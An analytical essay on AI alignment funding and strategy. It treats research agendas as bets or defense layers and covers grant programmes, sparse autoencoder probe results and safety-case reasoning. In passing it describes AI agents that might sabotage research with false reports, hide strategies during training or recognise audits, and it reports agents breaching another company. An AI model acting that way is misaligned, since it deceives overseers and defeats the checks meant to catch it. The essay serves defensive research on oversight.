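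Whether agendas are necessary parts or redundant layers affects who should get the next grant. If a system needs two parts that work 90 and 30 percent of the time, the whole works 27 percent of the time. Improving the weak part by ten points would add 9 points to the whole, while improving the strong part by ten would add only 3. The money should therefore go to the weak part unless it is much harder to improve. With redundant layers, halving either layer's miss rate halves the joint miss rate, so a developer can fund whichever halving is cheaper, even if that leaves the weak layer as it is.

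A funder who mistakes complements for substitutes can leave part of a system unchecked. Suppose the grid operator's proof checker covers the control software, while human judges with AI help cover the advice to engineers. If the proof checker gets much better, the funder might decide that the whole system is well protected and cut the money for the judges. The software would be as safe as before, but the advice would lose the only method meant to check it.

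Research programs can be complements even if the finished methods are substitutes. In the earlier example, a success in learning theory raised debate's chance of working from 0.2 to 0.5. A funder who drops debate also loses the part of learning theory's value that comes from improving debate. Scherer finds that learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for running them in parallel, while learning from the failures of finished projects strengthens the case for running them in sequence. A committee that scores each application separately can easily miss both effects.

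### How funders pay for alignment research

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs.

In Nelson's example, the air force commits the large sum to a design after its prototype has done well. Resolution, by contrast, can get its second sum by hiring the right people and needing the computing power. The published conditions don't require any particular research area to have succeeded, so the grant funds a portfolio of bets and leaves the choice among them to Resolution. Resolution describes its research areas as interacting, which suggests it sees them partly as complements.

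The base also includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to outside alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure it depends on, as a modest hedge against its own judgment. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, as one would expect from a funder that thinks delay is harmful. Results may matter more later, because Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works.

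The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, spreads less money over many more teams. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund. The UK AI Security Institute puts the first round at over £27 million, with a normal maximum of £1 million per grant. The average is about £450,000 per project.

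Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to work on a full application with a research sponsor. Dropping weak proposals this way takes little effort, but it compares plans, not results. The research fields vary widely, and Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists them from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography. The size and variety of the grants fit Nelson's first stage, in which a funder pays for many prototypes because nobody knows which design is good.

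The project's goals seem more like layers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may try to, and how to design systems that don't try. A developer could use a good solution to either problem as a backup for the other. The fund is betting on research that could later supply layers, so the two views are compatible here.

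Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has changed the emphasis of its calls for proposals. In 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months. Its guide described 21 research directions and about a hundred example projects, from adversarial testing to theory. A list that broad suits a funder who doesn't want to pick a winner yet. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious initiatives on critical, unsolved problems "that no one owns".

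Funding problems that nobody is working on fits the layers view more closely, because the money goes to whatever existing work leaves uncovered. It also makes sense if agendas are complements, where one missing part can make the others useless. But some problems are neglected because capable people looked at them and saw no way to make progress, so a gap in the field isn't always worth funding.

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Resolution's base grant would pay for 2,160 grants of that maximum size. The small grants are better value if a few weeks of experiments can show whether an idea is any good. But even two thousand of them may never properly test an idea that needs a large team working closely together for years, as Resolution believes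 its research does.

*Our grantmaking process* describes "hits-based giving", in which a fund accepts a high risk of failure for a chance of a very large success, as venture capital firms do with startups. Scherer found that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48 to 93 percent of the profits in the samples, which suggests that commercial inventions work this way. This approach suits research better than installed layers, because a failed research project costs only its grant, while a layer that catches nothing keeps costing money.

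*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* is narrower still and favors technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. This rule comes close to judging agendas purely as bets. A method that worked only on today's models would get nothing, however many dangerous cases it caught that other safeguards missed. That makes sense if unaligned superintelligence is by far the largest danger and today's layers won't hold against it. If superintelligence takes longer than expected, or if early AGI systems do much of the alignment research, the safeguards on ordinary models matter more than this rule allows.

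Funders also place bets by deciding whom to train. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) labels the projects on offer at four programs for new AI safety researchers (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. Garg calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". The description fits, because someone who spends a first fellowship on interpretability may well stay in that field for years. Counting projects by theme can show where the field is training people, but not how much protection they will add. Ten projects on slightly different probes might add little more protection than one, while a single project in a neglected area might add a lot.

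Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in grants, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Split among 60 grantmakers, $1 billion is about $17 million each. Grantmakers can spend that much far more easily on a few large organizations than on hundreds of small projects, so the shortage of grantmakers may be shaping the portfolio as much as anyone's view of alignment does. A mistaken opinion that most of them share could also leave several agendas without enough money at the same time.

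The grants also exclude much of the cost of layers. Outside researchers can invent a probe or a training method, but the developer has to build it into the model, deal with its false alarms and adapt it to the next model. AI companies will therefore probably pay for most of the work on layers, while philanthropists and governments pay for bets. A method like Y could do well in an outside project and still go unused if no company wants to pay to maintain it.

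### When the money itself is a common cause

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. AI safety would get only part of that. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's own agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

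In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several of the main safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could cut funding for agendas that have nothing technical in common. Writing in late November, after Anthropic had gone public, Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter had asked Claude, which estimated 10 percent, and said they would have guessed higher, but this is weak evidence for a forecast.

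Research bets would survive this fairly well. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crash that ends all six long shots before any of them succeeds. The chance of at least one success falls from 47 percent to

$$0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 0.42$$

A funding shortage would affect layers more, because they need money every year and the developers who pay for most of their upkeep would also be short of money. If neglect raised the existing safeguard's miss rate from 10 to 30 percent and Y's from 40 to 90 percent, the joint miss rate would rise from 4 to 27 percent.

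Another commenter on Chen's questions suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is worth much less in a world where AI has stalled. This is reasonable for bets on superintelligence, since researchers would probably have more time, but less convincing for layers, because people would keep using existing models. A developer that relies on layers should therefore keep a maintenance reserve whose value doesn't depend on AI share prices.

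## When has an agenda failed?

A maintenance reserve can keep a useless method funded, so developers and funders also need a way to tell when to stop paying for it. Whether a method has failed depends on what they wanted it for.

An agenda pursued as a bet has failed when nobody can reasonably expect it to solve alignment alone any more, or when a rival does the same job better. An agenda used as a layer of defense has failed when it catches no problems that the other layers miss, when the extra problems it catches don't justify the resources it takes, or when it makes people overconfident.

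A method can fail as a bet and still be a good layer of defense. In the budget example, method Y did worse than method X when each was used alone, but Y added more to the existing safeguard.

An agenda can also fail as a layer and still be a good bet. Suppose a developer's existing layers each miss at least 10 percent of dangerous cases alone, but only 4 percent together. A new method misses 8 percent alone, including every case that gets past all the existing layers. Someone who could run only one method should choose the new one, but the developer would gain nothing by adding it. Research that isn't ready to use is a more common example. A proof that debate works under simplified assumptions doesn't stop any dangerous actions today, but it may still be a good bet.

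A layer that works as well as its developers think can still do harm if it gives them false confidence. Suppose a new layer cuts the share of dangerous cases that every layer misses from 4 to 3 percent. Reassured, the developer gives the system riskier work, which doubles the number of dangerous cases from 1,000 to 2,000. The number that get through then rises from 40 to 60.

It is also safer to remove layers one at a time and measure again after each removal. If two layers catch exactly the same cases, each adds nothing while the other is in place, so both fail the test. A developer who removes both at once loses all the protection they gave.

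### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations, using only a few items from a long list each time. They hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to a concept a person can recognize. Nobody has to label the concepts first, so an SAE might find some that no one thought to look for.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help with the practical task of detecting when a user wants something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

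The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 new ones from other datasets. The new prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request) that the detectors hadn't seen in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

One detector was a linear probe that could use all of the activations, while the other could use only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues thought this restriction might help, because a detector with fewer inputs should be less likely to pick up coincidences in its training data.

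The linear probe did better. The researchers then retrained the SAEs on chat conversations, in case the original training data had held them back. The SAEs improved but still did worse than the probe. They did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, such as with brackets at the end, which a detector could use as a shortcut. The researchers cleaned up the data, which may also have helped the linear probe.

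After this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues didn't think the result alone justified this. But other teams had found that SAEs did poorly at steering a model's behavior and at removing knowledge from it, and most of the clear successes came from narrow or contrived settings. If SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a task where they beat simple methods. The team still recommended SAEs for investigating mysterious failures, and would consider returning to the research if someone fixed their main flaws or found a particularly promising direction.

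Smith and colleagues mostly tested SAEs as a bet. They compared SAEs with a rival and judged them against the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, which had been the best justification for investing so much in them. But the team would also have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to the linear probe while working in a substantially different way, which is closer to the test for a layer of defense.

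In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues went further by combining SAEs with simpler methods. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but the combinations didn't consistently beat combinations of simple methods alone. So on these tasks, SAEs seem to have failed as a layer too. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested a likely reason. An SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the original activations, which the linear probe uses directly. The SAE is therefore unlikely to catch much that the probe misses, at least when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it.

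The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the choice of task. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a detector handle new kinds of prompts, so doing worse on this task doesn't show that the SAE found the wrong concepts. Marks also thinks that when a simple method that uses no interpretability does better, people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, not just in SAEs.

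Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies may rely on their gender. Researchers can find the SAE latents related to gender and switch them off, without examples that separate gender from occupation. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well here, which makes the example weaker evidence for SAEs. Another commenter doubts that the problem will come up often, because people could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

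In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, some of the researchers who published negative results still consider it reasonable for someone with a promising direction to work on a more ambitious version of SAEs, but they warn against concluding that current SAEs are great.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by late 2025, the DeepMind team had shifted its interpretability work from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that matter directly for safety, with measurable tasks to check progress. As an example of the pragmatic approach, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's work on a model that recognized evaluations, where simply adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

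In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability probably dead. So Nanda has given up on interpretability as a bet that could solve alignment alone, but not on using it alongside other methods.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is a harder case, since it changed partly because the technology improved faster than expected. The £59 million programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems that could use them, and demonstrations in areas such as energy. The demonstrations were meant to show that using powerful AI through a gatekeeper that let through only verified outputs would be much less risky than using it through an ordinary chat interface.

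ARIA (2025) offered one organization an £18 million grant for the second part of the programme, with applications due on October 1. Shortly before the deadline, David Dalrymple, then the programme director, told colleagues they would probably choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple told ARIA that the last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than expected, and that this made a special team worth much less.

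Ammann's programme then changed its demonstrations. As part of its move to cybersecurity, it dropped a planned funding call for physical systems, although existing projects could finish. The programme team said AI progress had falsified one of its hypotheses, which was that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. A gatekeeper protects people much less if they can get an equally capable model without one.

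Whether this bet failed depends on the part of the plan. The bet that society would confine powerful AI to verified gatekeepers has failed for now, but not because anyone found a flaw in the mathematics. The special AI team became unnecessary because other people were doing the work. The tools became more useful because AI could now write far more of the proofs.

Those tools now function more like a layer of defense. Ammann plans to use them partly for monitoring, and describes this as adding defense in depth. The programme also depends more openly on other alignment work. Ammann says that how much AI can help with formal methods still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

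Any programme that fails at its original goal can call the failure a change of role, so it matters whether the new role can fail too. ARIA cancelled a large grant at the last moment and admitted that a hypothesis was false, but the money stayed in the programme. Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends in late 2027, which makes it hard to judge the programme in time to change anything.

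The 2026 funding call offers a better check, because it was open to teams that would build verified security software and teams that would try to break in. An earlier US military research program gives some reason for optimism, since its verified software held up under sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that carried people. But if attackers keep getting around the new software in ways that matter, even though every proof is valid, ARIA should conclude that the method has failed in its new role.

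### Dropping bets too early and keeping layers too long

The two tests tend to go wrong in opposite directions. A promising bet may look bad because it hasn't had time to mature.

Suppose a funder supports six independent long shots, each with a 10 percent chance of eventually working, and tests them after two years. A program that will work has an even chance of passing this early test, and one that won't work has a 10 percent chance. If a program fails the test, its chance of eventually working is

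$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.058$$

This is lower than 10 percent, but not hopeless. If the funder drops every program that fails, the chance of at least one success falls from 47 to 26 percent. The rule can still be reasonable, because it ends 86 percent of programs early on average and frees that money for new ones. But it is a bad rule if there are no good new programs to fund, or if new programs don't have time to catch up.

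A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more strongly that it is nearly impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. This is a good reason to leave some research free of practical tests, but it doesn't help much with choosing which research, since many unsuccessful theories also had no obvious use.

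*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that practical tests can favor the wrong work. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals and tools to study them, but their work competes with simple methods that need neither. The projects that survive may then be the ones that beat a benchmark rather than the ones that helped anyone understand the model. This matters most to someone betting on understanding, because a developer who only wants another layer has good reason to prefer the simpler method if it catches the same cases.

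Layers have the opposite problem, because nearly every method catches something, and its supporters can use that to justify keeping it. Even a complete lack of catches may not settle the matter. Suppose the other layers miss 40 out of 1,000 staged dangerous cases, and the layer under review catches none of those 40. If it really catches a share $s$ of such cases, the chance of this result is

$$(1-s)^{40}$$

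This stays above 5 percent until $s$ reaches about 7 percent. So the layer might still stop about 3 in every 1,000 dangerous cases, and its supporters can reasonably ask for more tests. The developer can avoid an endless argument by asking whether the layer would be worth its cost even if it stopped those three. If it wouldn't, more tests are unnecessary. But if each missed case could be a catastrophe, stopping three in a thousand may be very valuable.

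### How well can people judge alignment research?

All of this assumes that someone can tell good research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models do this with proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

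At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 percent. But when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent. For the final test, they also required the scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

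So the 77 percent describes fairly clear choices, and a funder's difficult decisions are more like the pairs that the researchers filtered out. We can get a rough idea of what these numbers imply by supposing that each pair has a right answer, and that two equally good judges each find it with probability $a$, independently of each other. They agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 77 percent would then mean that each judge is right about 87 percent of the time, and agreement of 53 percent would mean about 62 percent. In the fighter aircraft example, a test that was right 80 percent of the time was too inaccurate to justify paying for a second prototype, unless delay was expensive. Real judges may also share mistakes, which would make them agree more often without being right more often.

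In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, caused 23 percent, and different views of how much importance, novelty and ease should count caused 21 percent. More careful reading won't resolve the last two kinds, though experiments might settle some of the disagreements about facts.

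The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs. Most of the others scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, according to Baig and colleagues. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences don't mean much. Still, none came close to the researchers' estimated 77 percent.

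The researchers also had little information to work with. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A funder reviewing an agenda can spend weeks on it and look at results. *TASTE* is therefore better evidence about choosing bets at the start than about deciding when to stop, and the second decision may be easier.

AI models already do much better when the problem is fixed and success is measurable. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best expert attempts. It reached the same score with less than half the computing for experiments, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

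This suggests that a funder could have AI run many more comparisons between alignment methods, including combinations of them, but shouldn't yet rely on it to decide which comparisons matter. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in models asked to propose research based on papers available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers pursued in 2026, but matched the specific approaches much less closely. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than a failed experiment would be, because doing something different from human researchers isn't always a mistake.

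### Stopping rules and negative results

Since judgment is this unreliable, it helps to agree on a stopping rule before the results come in. A stopping rule specifies what result would end or shrink a project and when someone will check. Without one, the people running a disappointing project can keep arguing that the last test was unfair, and people who never liked it can treat any bad result as final.

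*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the DeepMind team, recommends setting a time limit on exploratory research and then checking any insight on a measurable task. It also advises trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only if those fail. This advice would have helped with sparse autoencoders, because comparing them with linear probes takes little work, and researchers could have done it before the field invested so heavily in them.

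For a bet, the rule should usually allow for more than one bad result. In the example of the six long shots, suppose the funder drops a program only after it fails two early tests, and that the results of the tests are independent. The chance of at least one success is then

$$1 - 0.925^6 \approx 0.37$$

compared with 26 percent if one failure is enough. The funder has to pay for another round of research on programs that mostly won't work. The second test also needs to be different from the first, because repeating a test that is unfair to the method will give the same wrong answer.

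A developer could judge whether a layer has failed by comparing the whole defense with and without it on each new model. The rule might be to remove the layer if it stops fewer than 5 extra cases per 1,000 on two models in a row, unless it costs almost nothing to run. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed case would be. The developer should also decide in advance what result would justify restoring the layer, since a method that adds nothing today may be useful against a different model.

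Supporters of a method should help choose the test. After the results were out, Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed about whether detecting harmful prompts was a fair task for SAEs. If they had agreed beforehand on a task where interpretability ought to have an advantage, a loss would have been much harder to explain away. Critics should also help choose the test, because supporters may otherwise pick something too easy.

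Other people can learn from a failed project only if someone publishes the result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues noted that surprisingly few researchers had reported sparse autoencoders failing to help with practical tasks. The promising studies they reviewed each looked at a single example. A funder who read only the successes could easily have overestimated how dependable the method was.

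Even published results can be easy to miss. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled a 2023 project, done before most of the work on SAEs, which found that linear probes were very good at classification. The results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that the results should have been a separate paper.

A negative result can also leave behind a useful test for later attempts to fix the method. Smith and colleagues point out that after another team found SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models, researchers made that team's experiment part of a benchmark for later SAEs.

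Researchers are more likely to report failures if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it. Resolution seems to recognize this, since it advertised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* for someone to help decide how to divide money among its research bets and to sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". Such a culture should be easier to sustain in an organization with many bets, because staff whose bet fails can move to another. A company may find it harder to be open about a layer it still uses, because a detailed account of what the layer misses would help attackers. It could share those details privately with outside evaluators and publish them once it has replaced the layer.

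## What does each view ask of a safety case?

Outside evaluators who know what each layer misses still have to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. The developers' safety case has to give them good reasons to think that it is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. A claim might be that a model can't carry out some harmful task, and the evidence might be test results. The argument would be the reasons those results support the claim.

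### A case for one method and a case for a stack

Suppose the grid operator relies on a proof checker alone to keep dangerous settings off the network. The developers must show that no setting the checker approves can overload a line if their assumptions hold. They must also show that the assumptions do hold. The specification has to cover every serious danger, the model of the network has to be accurate enough, the checker can't have serious bugs, and every setting has to go through the checker before it reaches the grid. The case needs all of these claims, so serious doubt about any of them makes the safety of the whole system doubtful.

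If the operator uses three layers, no single layer has to be enough on its own. The developers can admit that human judges miss a third of dangerous settings. But they have to establish an upper limit on how often all three layers miss the same setting, and show that staff keep every layer switched on and that no layer makes another less effective.

The limit on joint misses is the hard part to establish. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test cases without a failure. If the tests resemble real use, this gives 99 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases. By the same reasoning, a limit of one in a hundred takes about 460 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about 4.6 million.

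Developers can multiply the limits from separate tests of each layer only if the layers fail independently, which these tests don't check. If three layers do fail independently and each passes 460 tests, multiplying their limits gives a joint limit of one in a million from only about 1,400 tests. The developers could instead run the whole stack on the same 4,603 cases. If at least one layer catches each case, they can claim only a joint miss rate below one in a thousand, but the tests support that claim without assuming independence.

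Developers also have to keep the case up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for departing from the practice it borrows from safety-critical industries. Engineers there use the case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards, while AI researchers mostly use it to justify a finished system. Lee and colleagues add that many organizations build on models that another company maintains and can change without notice. If the grid operator builds on such a model, one update could change what all three layers miss.

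### Layers in the system and legs in the argument

A layer is a protection in the system, while an argument leg is one of several separate lines of reasoning that support the same claim. They are easy to confuse because engineers recommend having more than one of each. A system with only one layer, such as a proof checker, can have a safety case with two legs if the developers both prove that the checker is sound and test it on thousands of dangerous programs. If all the evidence comes from a single test, the case has only one leg, even if the system has three layers.

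Discovering that a leg of the safety case is unsound gives people less reason to trust the system but doesn't change how safe it is. When a layer stops working, the system becomes more dangerous, even if nobody notices and the safety case still looks convincing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe several ways to build a two-legged argument. Engineers can combine a proof with statistical tests, or combine evidence about how a team built the software with an evaluation of the finished product. They can also back up a complicated argument with a simple one, or give the same evidence to two teams of analysts who don't talk to each other. The safety case for the protection software at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power plant had two legs.

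The same alignment agenda can supply a layer of defense or a leg of the safety case's argument. A probe that blocks suspicious actions while the model works is a layer. An audit before release that looks for deception in the model's activations supplies evidence for a leg, but it won't stop anything the model does later. Agendas that funders reject as rival bets can therefore still be useful. If funders choose debate as the training method and drop interpretability, developers can still use interpretability to audit the debate-trained model. The results would belong in the safety case because they concern the system being deployed.

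### How much a second leg adds

Every leg depends on assumptions, such as that test cases resemble real ones. Suppose tests would leave a 1 percent doubt about a claim if their assumptions were certain, but the developers are only 99 percent sure of those assumptions. If a false assumption could mean that the claim is false, the total doubt is about 2 percent. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce the total below 1 percent, but a second leg with different assumptions might.

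How much the second leg helps depends on what the two legs share. Suppose each has a 0.10 chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01. Now suppose that both legs assume the model can't tell when people are testing it, and that there is a 0.05 chance that this is false and ruins both. For each leg's total to stay at 0.10, its chance of being unsound for some other reason must be 0.05/0.95. The chance that both are unsound is then

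$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 0.053$$

This is more than five times the figure for independent legs, and nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption. Adding a third leg with the same weakness would only lower the figure to about 0.050. If the developers instead did enough research to halve their doubt about the shared assumption, the figure with two legs would be about 0.028.

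In a similar example from Bloomfield and Littlewood, each leg's assumptions have a 10 percent chance of being false, and its evidence leaves 10 percent doubt even if they are true. One leg gives 81 percent confidence in the claim. A second leg raises this to 85.5 percent if there is a 5 percent chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 89.1 percent if that chance is 1 percent. Confidence can't exceed 90 percent in this example because they cautiously treat two legs with true assumptions as no better than one.

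Pairing tests with a proof gives a better result, because a valid proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true. With the same 10 percent doubts and independent assumptions, the pair gives 98.1 percent confidence. This is a good reason to use formal methods in a safety case when engineers can write a specification, even if they also trust their tests.

### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this pair of legs in more detail. In the model, an expert wants to know whether a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The proof relies on a specification, and the tests rely on an "oracle", whatever decides if each test result is correct. People who misunderstand what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

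In the most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. But this expert thinks there is only a 0.10 chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, and that chance would be 0.175 if the errors were independent. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between correct specifications and correct oracles as positive, but their probabilities make it negative. If it were positive and equally strong, their formula would give a doubt of about 0.09 for the two legs together. In another of their examples, the two kinds of error tend to occur together, and adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

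They also looked for cases in which a second leg does harm, and found one.

| Evidence | Confidence that the system meets the claim |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Good test results or a successful proof would each raise the expert's confidence on its own. But an expert who already has the good test results should become less confident on learning that the proof succeeded, with their doubt increasing almost ninetyfold.

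This expert starts out nearly sure that the system has some fault, even if it rarely matters, and that a proof attempt against a correct specification would expose it. The expert therefore gives such an attempt less than a 1 percent chance of success. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that an attempt against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a successful proof is a sign that the specification may be wrong. The expert also thinks that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which would make the 10,006 tests worthless.

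Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, such as being nearly certain at the start that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. They couldn't find an example of the reverse, in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowers confidence.

Something similar could easily happen with AI audits, though. If auditors expect a thorough audit of any new model to find at least a few problems, a perfectly clean result should make them wonder whether the model recognized the audit. They could check by running the same audit on a model with deliberately planted flaws. If the audit usually finds those flaws, a clean result on the new model is much better evidence.

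### How much confidence a case needs

Even a sensible amount of doubt can outweigh everything else in a case. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes that a system's chance of failure per use is below $y$, with a doubt of $x$ that this is true. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next use is then at most

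$$x + y - xy$$

Safety assessors sometimes aim for a stronger claim than they need, to leave room for doubt. To show that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses, they might argue that it fails less than once in ten thousand. By this formula, they would still need 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger claim. To show less than one failure in 100,000 uses, they would need more than 99.999 percent confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed that much.

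The worst case is deliberately harsh, but the authors also saw a milder form of the problem when they asked 12 experts to judge a safety function. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in a hundred uses. Yet their judgments implied an average failure rate of about one in a hundred, because a small chance that the system is much worse than expected raises the average a lot.

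This affects how developers should divide their effort between layers and the case for them. Take three layers with a calculated joint miss rate of 0.027, and suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the calculation is badly wrong and every dangerous case gets through. The overall miss rate is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.027 \approx 0.124$$

A fourth layer would lower the calculated rate to 0.0081, but the overall rate only to about 0.107. Halving the doubt about the calculation would lower the overall rate to about 0.076 without adding a layer.

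*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify confidence in one claim from a safety case about cyberattacks: that developers can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The claim has seven supporting parts, all of them necessary. To be 95 percent confident in the whole claim, the developers would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With illustrative figures of 60 to 90 percent for the parts, confidence in the whole claim is about 17 percent.

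Barrett and colleagues used two simple ways of combining probabilities, and both treat every claim as necessary. Each uncertain claim added to a case therefore lowers the combined probability, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one that leaves out its assumptions. They think the results might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, because a mistake in one argument wouldn't then defeat the claim.

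### What recent AI safety cases rest on

The most detailed safety case for a single alignment method is a sketch of what developers might argue in the future. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data center for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then sends back a report. The developers then reset the data center. They train the agent through debate and continue this training while they use it.

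The sketch needs four claims to be true. Training must have brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the debate game. Debaters near that equilibrium must give wrong answers in only a small share of cases. That share must stay small during use, and errors that rare must not be enough to cause unacceptable harm. If developers were 90 percent sure of each claim and the claims were independent, they could be only 66 percent sure that all four were true.

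Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong safety case from their sketch yet. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. The case also needs a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments don't win. Their preferred version has one debater break a claim into smaller ones while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. It works only when small changes in those estimates don't change the final answer. For other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

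The sketch uses many kinds of evidence, including proofs, training results and trial debates with human judges, but each kind supports a different part of a single argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with separate arguments based on the model's behavior or its internal workings, and think this might make a decent case even if each argument has flaws. If a second, independent argument also gave 66 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is sound would be about 88 percent.

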